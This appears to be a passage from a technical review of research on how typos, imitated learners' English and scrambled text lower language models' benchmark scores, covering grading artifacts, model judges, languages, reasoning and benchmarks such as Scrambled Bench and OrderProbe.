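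Another model might always get 40 of 100 items right, always get 40 wrong, and get the remaining 20 right in half of the conditions. It has ten times as many unstable items as the previous model, but its brittleness score is only 0.2, because the stable differences between easy and hard items make up most of the variance. Romanou and colleagues report that prompt sensitivity accounts for about half of the variance in most open models, but this share alone doesn't show how many answers changed. The variance due to prompts, before it is divided by the total variance, would show this, as would the number of unstable items.

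The prompt part of the variance also includes random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each item once per condition, so they couldn't separate this variation from the effect of a perturbation. They therefore describe their figure as an upper bound on that effect. If someone ran the same clean text four times and labelled the runs as four conditions, a model whose answers vary randomly would still get a positive brittleness score. With several runs for each item and condition, the variance would split into three parts, and the third would measure this randomness.

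### Two kinds of error at once

People who misspell words may also make grammar mistakes, so a test of each error type alone can be misleading. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* compares four versions of each item: clean, with imitated learners' English (ESL), with typos, and with both. Its interaction score is

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{ESL}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{both}},$$

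where each $\Delta$ is the drop from the clean version.

Suppose a model scores 80% on the clean version, 74% with learners' English and 76% with typos. The separate drops are 6 and 4 points, so if the effects simply add, the drop with both will be 10 points. If the model scores 72% with both, the drop is 8 points and $\delta$ is +2, which means the combination does less harm than the sum of the separate effects. If it scores 67%, the drop is 13 points and $\delta$ is −3, which means the combination does more harm than the sum.

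Two kinds of errors combined can lower a score by less than the sum of their separate drops. If grammar mistakes alone and typos alone would each make a model fail the same item, that item counts in both separate drops but only once in the combined one. The combined drop can also be larger than the sum, because a model may use one part of a sentence to make up for errors in another. For example, it may recover a misspelled word when the grammar is correct but fail when the grammar is wrong too.

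When the two error types act independently, $\delta$ is above zero. If each one alone makes a model fail a random quarter of the items it had right, both together make it fail $1 - 0.75^2$, or 44%, rather than 50%. For a model with a clean score of 80%, that gives a $\delta$ of +5 points. Limits on the scores can also raise $\delta$. If learners' English and typos each lower a score from 60% to 35% in a four-option test, adding the two drops predicts a score of 10% for the combination. But guessing alone gives about 25%, so $\delta$ will be around +15 however badly the errors interact.

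The measured interactions were mostly small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, $\delta$ was close to zero on average. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% on the clean version, 71.7% with English modelled on that of Arabic speakers, 91.0% with typos at MulTypo's 70% rate, and 64.6% with both. The separate drops add up to 30.9 points and the combined drop is 32.2, so $\delta$ is −1.3. On MMLU, the average $\delta$ was within about 1.3 points of zero for three of the four models, but about +11 for Llama 3 8B. Guessing among MMLU's four options limits how far scores can fall, which may partly explain Llama 3 8B's result.

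Averages over models can hide opposite effects. On MT-Bench, where a language model rates conversations on a scale from 0 to 5, $\delta$ averaged −0.03 across models but ranged from +0.12 for Qwen2.5 7B to −0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These values are on a different scale from the $\delta$ values for accuracy, so an average of the two would not be meaningful.

### When the grading program creates the difference

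Typos can change the form of a model's answer as well as its content, and the form may affect how a program grades it. In an experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus fell by 9% as the typo rate rose to 16%, while the accuracy of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, rose by 22%.

The experimenters first suspected that Haiku's accuracy rose with typos because harder text made it put more effort into its answers, but those answers got shorter as typos increased. Two versions of Haiku showed the gain, while small models from four other companies did not. The gain also disappeared on two other benchmarks, where typos lowered Haiku's accuracy, as expected.

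The gain came from how the grading program extracted the code. Haiku often wrote several code blocks in one answer, and the program graded only the last one. If an earlier block contained the solution and the last one was, say, a short usage example, Haiku got no credit. As the typo rate rose, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one in about 20% of cases, so the program more often graded the right code. When the experimenters graded every block, the gain disappeared.

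Using the same grading program for both versions doesn't prevent this problem. In this case, the program worked better on answers to misspelled prompts than on answers to clean ones. Other graders for BigCodeBench take the first code block or the longest valid one, and each could produce a different apparent effect. Researchers should count how often the program fails to find a proper answer in each version, and read a sample of the items whose result changed between versions.

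A model can also lose points for reproducing errors from the prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that splitting words in HumanEval prompts lowered scores sharply because models copied the splits into their code. One model wrote "numbe r" instead of the variable name "number", so the program would not run even though its logic was right. A user would have trouble with this code too, so the lower score reflects a real problem, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer program.

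### Model judges and noisy text

For tasks without a single right answer, researchers often have another language model grade the answers. Typos can affect the grading model as well as the model under test. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model that graded students' answers was less accurate when the answers contained typos or errors from text-recognition software.

For MT-Bench, the study of learners' English and typos compared the judge's scores with human ratings. The judge's scores were on average 0.37 points higher than the human ones for answers to clean prompts, and 0.32 points lower for answers to prompts with typos. If that 0.69-point difference held generally, the judge alone could produce a larger drop than the study measured for any of its four models at the highest typo rate (0.22 to 0.52 points). The comparison is too weak to show that this happened, because it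 used only 24 answers per condition and different answers in each, but it is a good reason to check the judge separately on each version. A simple precaution is to show the judge the clean question in every case, so that only the answers differ.

Ryu and colleagues tested judges by adding errors to the text being judged. Each of their 3,822 passages answers a question about two people, such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina. The judge decides whether the passage sides with one person or neither, and a verdict that it sides with one counts as biased. Ryu and colleagues compared each judge's verdict on a noisy passage with its verdict on the clean one, because the judges disagree with one another even on clean text.

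With typos in about 30% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only 2 from biased to neutral. It had judged about 2,100 of the clean passages neutral and 1,700 biased, so many verdicts could have changed in either direction. The share of passages it called biased rose from about 45% to 51%, although the passages still made the same claims. Someone who used this judge to compare bias in edited articles and careless online posts would find more bias in the posts, even if the two were equally biased.

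Ryu and colleagues suggest this happens because a judge has to take in the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict, but can reach a biased one from a single readable fragment. They did not test this explanation or check whether the new verdicts followed the stereotype, and no human checked that the noisy passages kept their meaning. However, the result doesn't depend on a few odd questions. With a mixture of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, changes towards bias outnumbered the reverse in 41 of the 42 question templates and tied in the other.

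The effect was much weaker in stronger judges. GPT-5.4 changed 30 verdicts from neutral to biased and 24 from biased to neutral, a difference that chance can easily explain. In all, 1.7% of its verdicts changed between the clean and noisy versions. That is within the range that *Exact on Paper* found between identical runs of another system, so without repeated runs on the clean passages, it is unclear whether the typos affected GPT-5.4.

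## How much errors lower the scores of language models

When about one word in ten contains a typo, the more capable models in recent studies typically lose one to three percentage points. When at least half the words contain typos, models commonly lose four to ten points, and small models can lose nearly twenty. Missing words can lower scores as much as typos do, and the same typos can have little effect on one test but greatly lower scores on another.

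### Typos at different rates

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* shows most clearly how scores fall further as the error rate rises. It added MulTypo's typos to GSM8K's maths problems at three rates. The last two columns give the results with imitated learner English (ESL), averaged over eight first languages.

| Model | Clean | Typos, 10% | Typos, 40% | Typos, 70% | ESL | ESL and typos, 70% |
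|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 40.8% |

At the 10% rate, all four models lost between 1.3 and 2.7 points. At 70%, the two stronger models lost about 6 points and the two small ones about 19. The stronger models made few mistakes on clean text, so even a loss of about 6 points greatly increased their number of mistakes. GPT-5.2 got 3.2% of the clean problems wrong and 9.0% of those with the most typos.

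Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured similar losses on a simpler task. They tested typed decision models, which receive a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The models had to identify what a person wanted from a voice assistant in 1,000 Portuguese and 1,000 English requests from the MASSIVE dataset. With typos in 10% of the words, the accuracy of Jev 1.13, a commercial model, fell from 95.0% to 93.9% in Portuguese and from 96.1% to 94.7% in English. Laya, an open model, lost 4.6 points in Portuguese and 6.4 in English. A version of Laya trained further on this task scored 97.3% on the clean text in both languages and lost 2.9 points in Portuguese and 2.4 in English.

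Even losses this small can matter. Software may let such a model decide alone only when its confidence is above a threshold chosen to make 95% of those decisions correct. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text and applied them to text with typos, either alone or mixed with other errors. In nine of the twelve conditions, Jev's decisions no longer reliably reached 95% accuracy.

A search for the most damaging typos gave much worse results. Brom and Weigang tried many single typos on each of 200 Portuguese requests and kept the one that most reduced the probability of the model's original decision. One typo changed the further-trained Laya's decision on 27.5% of the requests, and three typos changed it on 77.5%. In an English example, the model gave "open temperature" a 0.9993 probability of being a weather query, but it classified "open temprature" as a request to play music.

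Models also differ widely in how well they handle random typos on this task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, which had to write the name of the right category for each of 500 English requests from MASSIVE. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by only 1.3 points, Llama 3.1 8B by 6.9, and a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 25.9. Qwen2 7B, which had the highest accuracy on clean text at 71.8%, lost 11.7 points. The test used a single set of random typos, so another set could change these figures by a few points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

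Swapping neighbouring words lowered the accuracy of the 28 models with reasonable clean accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Brom and Weigang mention that the text of MASSIVE is already in lower case, so converting the requests to lower case probably didn't change them. The conversion made a difference of exactly 0.0 points for each of the 28 models, which Ganesh and colleagues present as a sign that missing capitals don't affect models.

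### What Brittlebench's worst drops include

The best-known figures for leading models come from the October 2026 version of Brittlebench, in which Romanou and colleagues report word-level drops of 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 points for GPT-5, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The reported drop is the largest of those caused by six word-level changes: typos, missing function words, extra spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words. The figures therefore don't measure the effect of typos alone.

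Random spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores the most. The program had a 10% chance of inserting one to ten spaces after each character, which breaks up about a third of five-letter words, and few people type like that. Typos alone lowered Claude's score by 4.28 points on average, and by only about 2% on MMLU. GPT-5's largest drop, however, came from typos.

The table compares the effect of typos with the average effect of three kinds of paraphrase. A negative number means the score rose.

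| Model | Clean score | Drop from typos | Largest word-level drop | Average drop from paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 (random spaces) | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0% | 9.3 | 9.3 (typos) | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 (typos) | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 8.5 (typos) | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 9.3 (typos) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 (typos) | 0.8 |
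| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 7.1 (typos) | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 (random spaces) | −2.6 |

GPT-5's clean score is lower than that of Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model, so GPT-5 performed far below its best on this test. It also lost about 5 points when the questions were paraphrased with every word spelled correctly, and about 4 when the prompt gave it a persona. Something about the set-up evidently made its score fall after almost any change to the wording. Compared with paraphrasing, typos lowered GPT-5's score by about 4.3 more points and Claude's by about 4.2 more. This comparison is rough, because paraphrases and typos change different amounts of text, but it suggests that GPT-5 may not be much worse than Claude at reading misspelled words.

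The averages also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues estimated the resulting uncertainty by repeatedly drawing six benchmarks at random from their six, with repeats allowed. The 95% interval for the largest word-level drop was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5.

All these typo drops were measured in a harsh setting, where each word had a 50% chance of getting typos, so they are consistent with the small losses that other studies found at 10%. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 2.5 and 3.3 points on GSM8K at the 40% rate, not much less than Claude's 4.3.

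### Missing words and learners' grammar

Dropping function words such as "of" and "the" lowered the scores of the models in Brittlebench by between 4.6 and 8.3 points. Claude lost slightly more points from this than from the typos. Merging or splitting words lowered most models' scores by less than 4 points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.3 points when words were split.

Text that imitated learners' English lowered scores much more on GSM8K, by about 20 points. The losses were almost the same for all four models: 19.6 points for GPT-5.2, 20.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 21.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 19.4 for Llama 3 8B. Such similar losses are odd if the test measures how well a model copes with bad grammar, because the stronger models coped with heavy typos far better than the weaker ones.

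The most likely explanation is that the rewriting made many of the problems unanswerable. A strong model can often work out the intended word from a garbled one, but it can only guess at a relation between numbers that the rewriting has removed. If about a fifth of the problems had lost essential information, every model would lose roughly a fifth of its score. Human raters found that at least a quarter of the ESL-style prompts had lost their meaning or key information, which fits this explanation.

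Scores also varied with the first language of the speakers whose English each setting imitated. For all four models, the French setting lowered scores the least, and the Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish settings lowered them the most. GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% with the French setting and 71.7% with the Arabic one. This pattern would arise if some settings damaged more of the problems than others. It is weak evidence of how well these models serve French or Arabic speakers, because the settings only imitate their English.

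Researchers could test this by scoring the models only on rewritten problems that people can still solve. Until then, the 20-point drop is better attributed to this rewriting procedure than to imperfect grammar.

### The same typos on different tests

The same study used three tests with free-form answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows explicit instructions, such as including a given keyword. In AlpacaFarm, a language model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, with ties counting half. MT-Bench is the set of conversations rated from 0 to 5. Each cell gives the score on clean prompts, then with ESL-style English, then with typos at the 70% rate.

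| Model | IFEval | AlpacaFarm | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4%, 64.3%, 52.9% | 92.2%, 85.8%, 91.4% | 4.40, 3.93, 4.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7%, 74.1%, 55.5% | 79.2%, 69.8%, 71.1% | 4.11, 3.92, 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7%, 50.2%, 43.4% | 44.7%, 39.3%, 39.4% | 3.66, 3.37, 3.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.0%, 50.2%, 37.7% | 67.9%, 58.3%, 56.4% | 3.54, 3.24, 3.07 |

At the same typo rate, GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 points on IFEval, the largest drop of the four models, and less than one point on AlpacaFarm. If a typo in an IFEval prompt changes a keyword that the answer must contain, a model that copies the keyword as typed will fail the check, however good the rest of its answer is. A judge that compares whole answers, as in AlpacaFarm, may miss the mistake.

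Programming tests can exaggerate the effect of errors for a similar reason. On HumanEval, the word-level changes in Brittlebench reduced the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the models copied damaged words into their code. Brittlebench's results on GSM8K are also hard to interpret. Qwen 3 32B fell from 65.1% to 50.2%, but its clean score was far below the 87.2% that the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B achieved in the study of learners' English and typos. The grading program probably rejected many right answers, and it is unclear from the scores how much of the drop this caused.

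Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on five tasks in several languages. They conclude that typos do the most harm in tasks that require reasoning. The average accuracy of the Qwen models on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, fell from about 40% on clean text to 27% at a 70% typo rate. On XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a 10% typo rate made almost no difference to the Qwen models' accuracy.

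Part of this contrast comes from guessing, which gives about 33% on XNLI, with its three possible answers, and close to zero on maths problems. When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on XNLI and from 53.8% to 38.8% on MGSM. The fall was larger on MGSM, but XNLI was not the more robust task, at least for this model, which lost more than half of its lead over guessing on XNLI and a little over a quarter of its score on MGSM.

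Guessing may also explain some puzzling results from Kodavali and Singh, who tested twelve open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as they added typos to more of the words, and Phi-3.5-mini had the largest drop, 10.6%. They found no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and suggest that the questions' difficulty hides the effect of the typos. Models of this size probably score little better than guessing on GPQA, so typos could not lower their scores much. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, Phi-4's score fell by 9.8%, while some weaker models' scores rose slightly.

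### Model size and training

Larger models lose a smaller share of their score to typos than smaller models do, but often lose about as many points. Zhao and colleagues report the relative drops at the 10% typo rate for instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions). The table also gives these drops in points, calculated from their published scores.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
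|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9%, or 2.4 points | 5.7%, or 2.9 points | 3.7%, or 2.3 points |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5%, or 1.7 points | 7.9%, or 2.5 points | 4.3%, or 1.7 points |
| Qwen 3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7%, or 1.7 points | 8.2%, or 4.0 points | 5.7%, or 2.9 points |

In two of the three model families, larger models lose a smaller share of their clean score. Measured in percentage points, the drop doesn't shrink steadily with size in any of the three, because the small models had few right answers to lose. The 1B version of Gemma averaged only about 24% on the clean tests.

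Model size seems to help more when the text is badly damaged. In Brittlebench, Qwen 3 lost 9.3 points with 4 billion parameters, 8.5 with 8 billion and 7.5 with 32 billion. Llama 3.1 lost 9.3 points with 8 billion parameters and 7.1 with 70 billion, although the smaller model started with a much lower score.

Instruction tuning raises scores on clean text but doesn't make models less sensitive to typos. Zhao and colleagues found that tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned versions. Typos in 40% of the words lowered the tuned Gemma models' scores on MGSM from about 48% to 33%. However, a model that solves more problems on clean text can also lose more points, so a larger drop doesn't mean that tuning made it worse at reading misspelled text.

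Scores rose with up to three worked examples in the prompt, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions stayed about the same. In Brittlebench, Qwen 3 32B lost 18.3 points to typos with worked examples and 7.5 without them, while the other open models lost about as much with examples as without, or less. Qwen's unusual result could come from a failure on one or two benchmarks, perhaps in the format of the answers.

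Training on misspelled text reduces the drop in scores. Brom and Weigang trained Laya twice on the same task, once on clean examples and once with random errors in half of them. On text with typos and other errors, the second version scored 1.6 points higher in Portuguese and 0.8 points higher in English, with no measurable loss on clean text. The gain in Portuguese was about half of what the first version had lost because of the errors.

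This gives some support to Kodavali and Singh's explanation for the weak results of the Phi models. Microsoft trained the models largely on synthetic and carefully filtered text, and that text may have contained few typos. Kodavali and Singh did not test this explanation, and Phi differs from the other models in many other ways.

### Languages and writing systems

The effect of typos in 10% of the words varied quite a lot between languages. The table shows the share of the clean score that each family lost in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A negative number means the score rose.

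| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and do better in languages that use the Latin alphabet. This is broadly true of Gemma and OLMo, except for Greek, but Qwen lost more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. Hindi is the only language in which all three families lost more than 8%. Not every test was available in every language, so some of these differences may come from the tests. In translation, Gemma handled typos in English source text better than typos in other languages.

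In Japanese, the effect of a typing error depends on what the input-method editor converts it into. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapping two letters before the conversion lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 56.2%, and replacing a letter lowered it to 54.2%. These errors often turn a word into a meaningless string. Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points, and errors in Latin text did not lower it.

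The wrong-word result is surprising, since this error can turn "currently" into "original sin". Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question usually contains enough information. The generator may also have left many questions unchanged, because it replaced only words from a prepared list, and the errors in Latin text could affect only questions that contained Latin letters or numerals. If so, the averages understate how much the errors lowered scores on the questions that did change.

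Letter swaps lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 73.8% on a test of common sense, but only from 56.3% to 53.8% on a Japanese version of MMLU. Commonsense questions tend to be short, so a single meaningless string may remove most of the information in the question. Each test had only 128 questions, so the results for individual models are imprecise. For example, one model gained 3.7 points when Latin letters were printed in their wide form, which should make no difference.

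### Written reasoning

Reasoning in writing before answering could help a model work out what a misspelled question means. Romanou and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 4.5 answer questions with and without written reasoning, using typos, missing function words and random spaces as the errors. Without written reasoning, the errors lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. Reasoning therefore reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15%. This reduction is statistically significant because the comparison covers more than 80,000 answers, but it is small.

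These clean scores are much higher than Claude's average of 78.6% in the main results. The comparison included only questions for which the program could extract an answer in both cases, and it pooled all the questions, so MMLU counted for far more than the small benchmarks. If the errors sometimes made Claude's answers harder to extract, that would lower its score in the main results but not in this comparison.

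Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate Claude's written reasoning from 0 to 100. The ratings were about two points lower for the altered questions, and reasoning that accompanied correct answers tended to be rated higher. They infer that reasoning protects a model from errors only when the errors don't worsen the reasoning. The ratings are weak evidence for this because GPT-5 could see the correct answer. It may have rated reasoning lower for leading to a different answer, although it was told to ignore whether the answer was right.

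Models trained to reason at length were not especially robust in the Japanese study. GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, lost 6.5 points when letters were swapped and 9.3 when they were replaced, more than the average model. On the commonsense questions, a version with extra reinforcement learning fell from 93.8% to 68.0% when letters were replaced, while Sarashina 3B, a much smaller model that answers directly, fell from 94.5% to 85.9%. But Mibayashi and Ohshima stopped each reasoning model after 1,024 tokens. Garbled questions may take longer to reason through, so some of these failures could be cases where the model reached the limit before it answered.

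The same problem is more severe in the voice-assistant test by Ganesh and colleagues, who allowed only 20 tokens. A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used all 20 on reasoning, so it scored zero even on clean text. The 25.9-point loss of the related 7B model is therefore no evidence that reasoning makes models more sensitive to typos.

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in each of five languages. Accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose, even though reasoning can help more on harder problems. The losses were larger in Russian and especially Bengali than in English, German and French. The largest model was the most robust to typos.

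None of these experiments ran a leading commercial model at its full reasoning effort. GPT-5 used minimal thinking in Brittlebench, and GPT-5.2 had to solve the GSM8K problems in at most 100 tokens. Claude's 0.41 points therefore measure the effect of asking for written reasoning, and a model that spends thousands of tokens reasoning about a question could gain more.

### Changes in ranking

Errors can change which model scores higher, especially when one model is much more sensitive to them than another. In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, Qwen2 7B scored 71.8% on clean voice-assistant requests and Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.4%. With typos, the two were about level at 60.1% and 61.1%, calculated from the reported drops. The one-point difference is only five of the 500 requests.

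Brom and Weigang observed a similar change. On clean requests, the version of Laya with further training was more accurate than Jev, by 2.3 points in Portuguese and 1.2 points in English. But with the heaviest mixture of errors in English, Jev was 2.7 points more accurate. A company that chose between them by their accuracy on clean text would pick the worse model for English messages with that many errors.

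Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the order of their six open models in 63% of cases. This figure covers every perturbation in Brittlebench, including paraphrases and quotation marks around the prompt, and it counts any change in the order, even when only two adjacent models swap. Two models with almost equal scores can swap by chance, and a single run per condition cannot rule this out.

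Spearman's rank correlation better shows how much the rankings changed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as models move further from their old places. Among six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and moving one model past two others gives 0.83. For typos, the correlation averaged 0.82 without worked examples and 0.95 with them. Quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt changed the rankings more than typos did, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 when there were no worked examples.

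In tests without worked examples, the six open models rank in the same order with typos as without when their scores are averaged over all six benchmarks. If Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are included, the only change is that Claude overtakes Qwen 3 32B for first place with typos, by 74.4% to 74.0%. Typos are therefore much more likely to mislead someone who compares similar models on one benchmark than someone who compares averages over several.

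### Are large models robust to typos?

Romanou and colleagues tested the common assumption that making models larger solves the problem, and they conclude that leading commercial models are about as sensitive to errors as smaller open ones. In their typo tests, however, Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest drop of the eight models, about half that of Qwen 3 8B. Their conclusion is based largely on the results for GPT-5 with minimal thinking and for random spaces, which lowered Claude's score more than those of most of the open models.

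How robust GPT-5.2 appears depends on the benchmark and the typo rate. It loses 1.3 points on maths problems with typos in 10% of the words, but 25.5 points on IFEval at a 70% rate. The maths test is closer to ordinary typing, while the IFEval test includes prompts from which the typos have removed information needed for the answer. The evidence suggests that strong models cope well, though not perfectly, with random typos at moderate rates.

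Most of that evidence comes from models about a year old or older. The newest general-purpose models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from late 2025, and most of the others are open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Jev 1.13 is from 2026 but only chooses among options. GPT-5.4 is newer than the three general-purpose models, but Ryu and colleagues tested it as a judge of misspelled passages, which is weak evidence of how well it answers misspelled questions.

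## Tasks that test the handling of disordered text

The experiments described so far add errors to a test of something else, such as science or arithmetic. Other benchmarks directly test how a model handles disordered text. The model may have to restore the original text, answer a question despite the disorder, or notice that something is wrong and say where.

A model can be asked to restore the question "What is teh captial of Frnace?" by rewriting it with correct spelling, to answer it with "Paris", or to proofread it by pointing out the three misspelled words. A correct answer doesn't show that the model could restore the question or find the mistakes, nor does a perfect restoration show that it knows the capital.

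"Disordered" can also describe text with no spelling errors. In Disordered-DABS, a 2024 benchmark by Guo and Vosoughi, a model summarises text that mixes material on different topics. A poor summary is weak evidence of how the model handles typos.

### Restoring and answering in Scrambled Bench

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) introduced Scrambled Bench in *Unnatural Error Correction*. They shuffled the letters within each word of sentences from news stories, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". In the recovery task, the model writes out the original sentence. In the question-answering task, it answers a clean multiple-choice question, such as which golfer won the tournament, using the scrambled sentence as evidence.

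The recovery and question-answering tasks make up for each other's weaknesses. Unscrambling a sentence is an unusual request, so a model that can read the text may still fail the recovery task because it doesn't follow the instruction. Answering questions is more familiar, but a model can sometimes guess the answer without reading the evidence. Cao and colleagues used news from March to August 2023 to make it unlikely that the models already knew the answers.

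They scored recovery by edit distance, the number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If $o_i$ is an original sentence, $s_i$ its scrambled version and $r_i$ the model's attempt, then

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{ED}(o_i, s_i) - \sum_i \mathrm{ED}(o_i, r_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{ED}(o_i, s_i)}.$$

A perfect restoration scores 100%, an unchanged copy of the scrambled sentence scores zero, and an output worse than the scrambled sentence gets a negative score. The measure weights all characters equally, so a model loses little for getting one name wrong, even if that name is the answer to the question.

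For question answering, they compared accuracy with scrambled evidence ($A_{\text{scr}}$) to accuracy with the original evidence ($A_{\text{orig}}$) and with evidence whose letters they had replaced at random ($A_{\text{rand}}$):

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{A_{\text{scr}} - A_{\text{rand}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{rand}}}.$$

The random-letter baseline matters because GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly even when the evidence was unreadable, so its raw accuracy would exaggerate how much it could read. The table gives the results for tests in which every letter of a word could move and the prompt contained no worked examples.

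| Model | Recovery rate | Accuracy, original evidence | Accuracy, scrambled | Accuracy, random letters | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 97.7% | 93.4% | 62.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% | 97.1% | 81.8% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 18.6% | 93.9% | 77.5% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | below 0 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 57.2% | 34.3% |
| Falcon 180B | below 0 | 84.7% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 28.4% |

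The scrambled sentences were on average about 135 edits away from the originals, while GPT-4's restorations were only 5.5 edits away. Most people would struggle to restore such sentences at all. Scrambling maths problems reduced GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%. In one published example, GPT-4 began its solution by rewriting the problem with the words unscrambled.

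Results for the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 show why the benchmark needs both tasks. The model restored little of the text but kept more than half of the gain from the evidence. With three worked examples in the prompt, its recovery rate doubled to 37.4%, so its low score came partly from failing to identify the task.

All these models are long out of date. Their results are still useful for comparing how well models restore text with how well they answer questions, because the same models did both tasks on text from the same source.

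### Expressions with only one right order

Scrambled Bench keeps the words in order, so each sentence has essentially one correct restoration. Shuffling the words can allow more than one. For example, a model could turn "cat the chased dog the" into "the dog chased the cat" or "the cat chased the dog". Both are good sentences, but a program that compares the output with the original would mark one of them wrong.

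Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoid this problem by using four-character expressions whose order is fixed, like that of "by hook or by crook" in English. Their benchmark, OrderProbe, has 3,543 such expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Native speakers removed any expression that had more than one standard form or whose characters could also form another established expression. Four characters have 24 possible orders, so each expression gives 23 shuffled inputs, or 81,489 in all. A model's restoration counts as correct only if it matches the original exactly.

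One Chinese expression, 倾国倾城, literally means "topple state, topple city" and describes a woman of extreme beauty. When the characters were in the wrong order, Qwen 3 8B explained it as the fall of a country and its cities, while DeepSeek's model gave the figurative meaning.

Without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, the twelve models restored 21.0% of the inputs on average, and the best of them restored 31.1%. The average rose to 31.2% with step-by-step reasoning and to 36.8% with three worked examples. People did much better on samples of the same inputs:

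| Script | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 25.2% | 88.6% |
| Traditional Chinese | 20.3% | 84.1% |
| Japanese | 19.7% | 72.8% |
| Korean | 5.7% | 46.5% |

Korean is hardest for both groups. A Korean syllable mainly records a sound, whereas a Chinese character usually has a meaning of its own, which helps the reader work out where it belongs.

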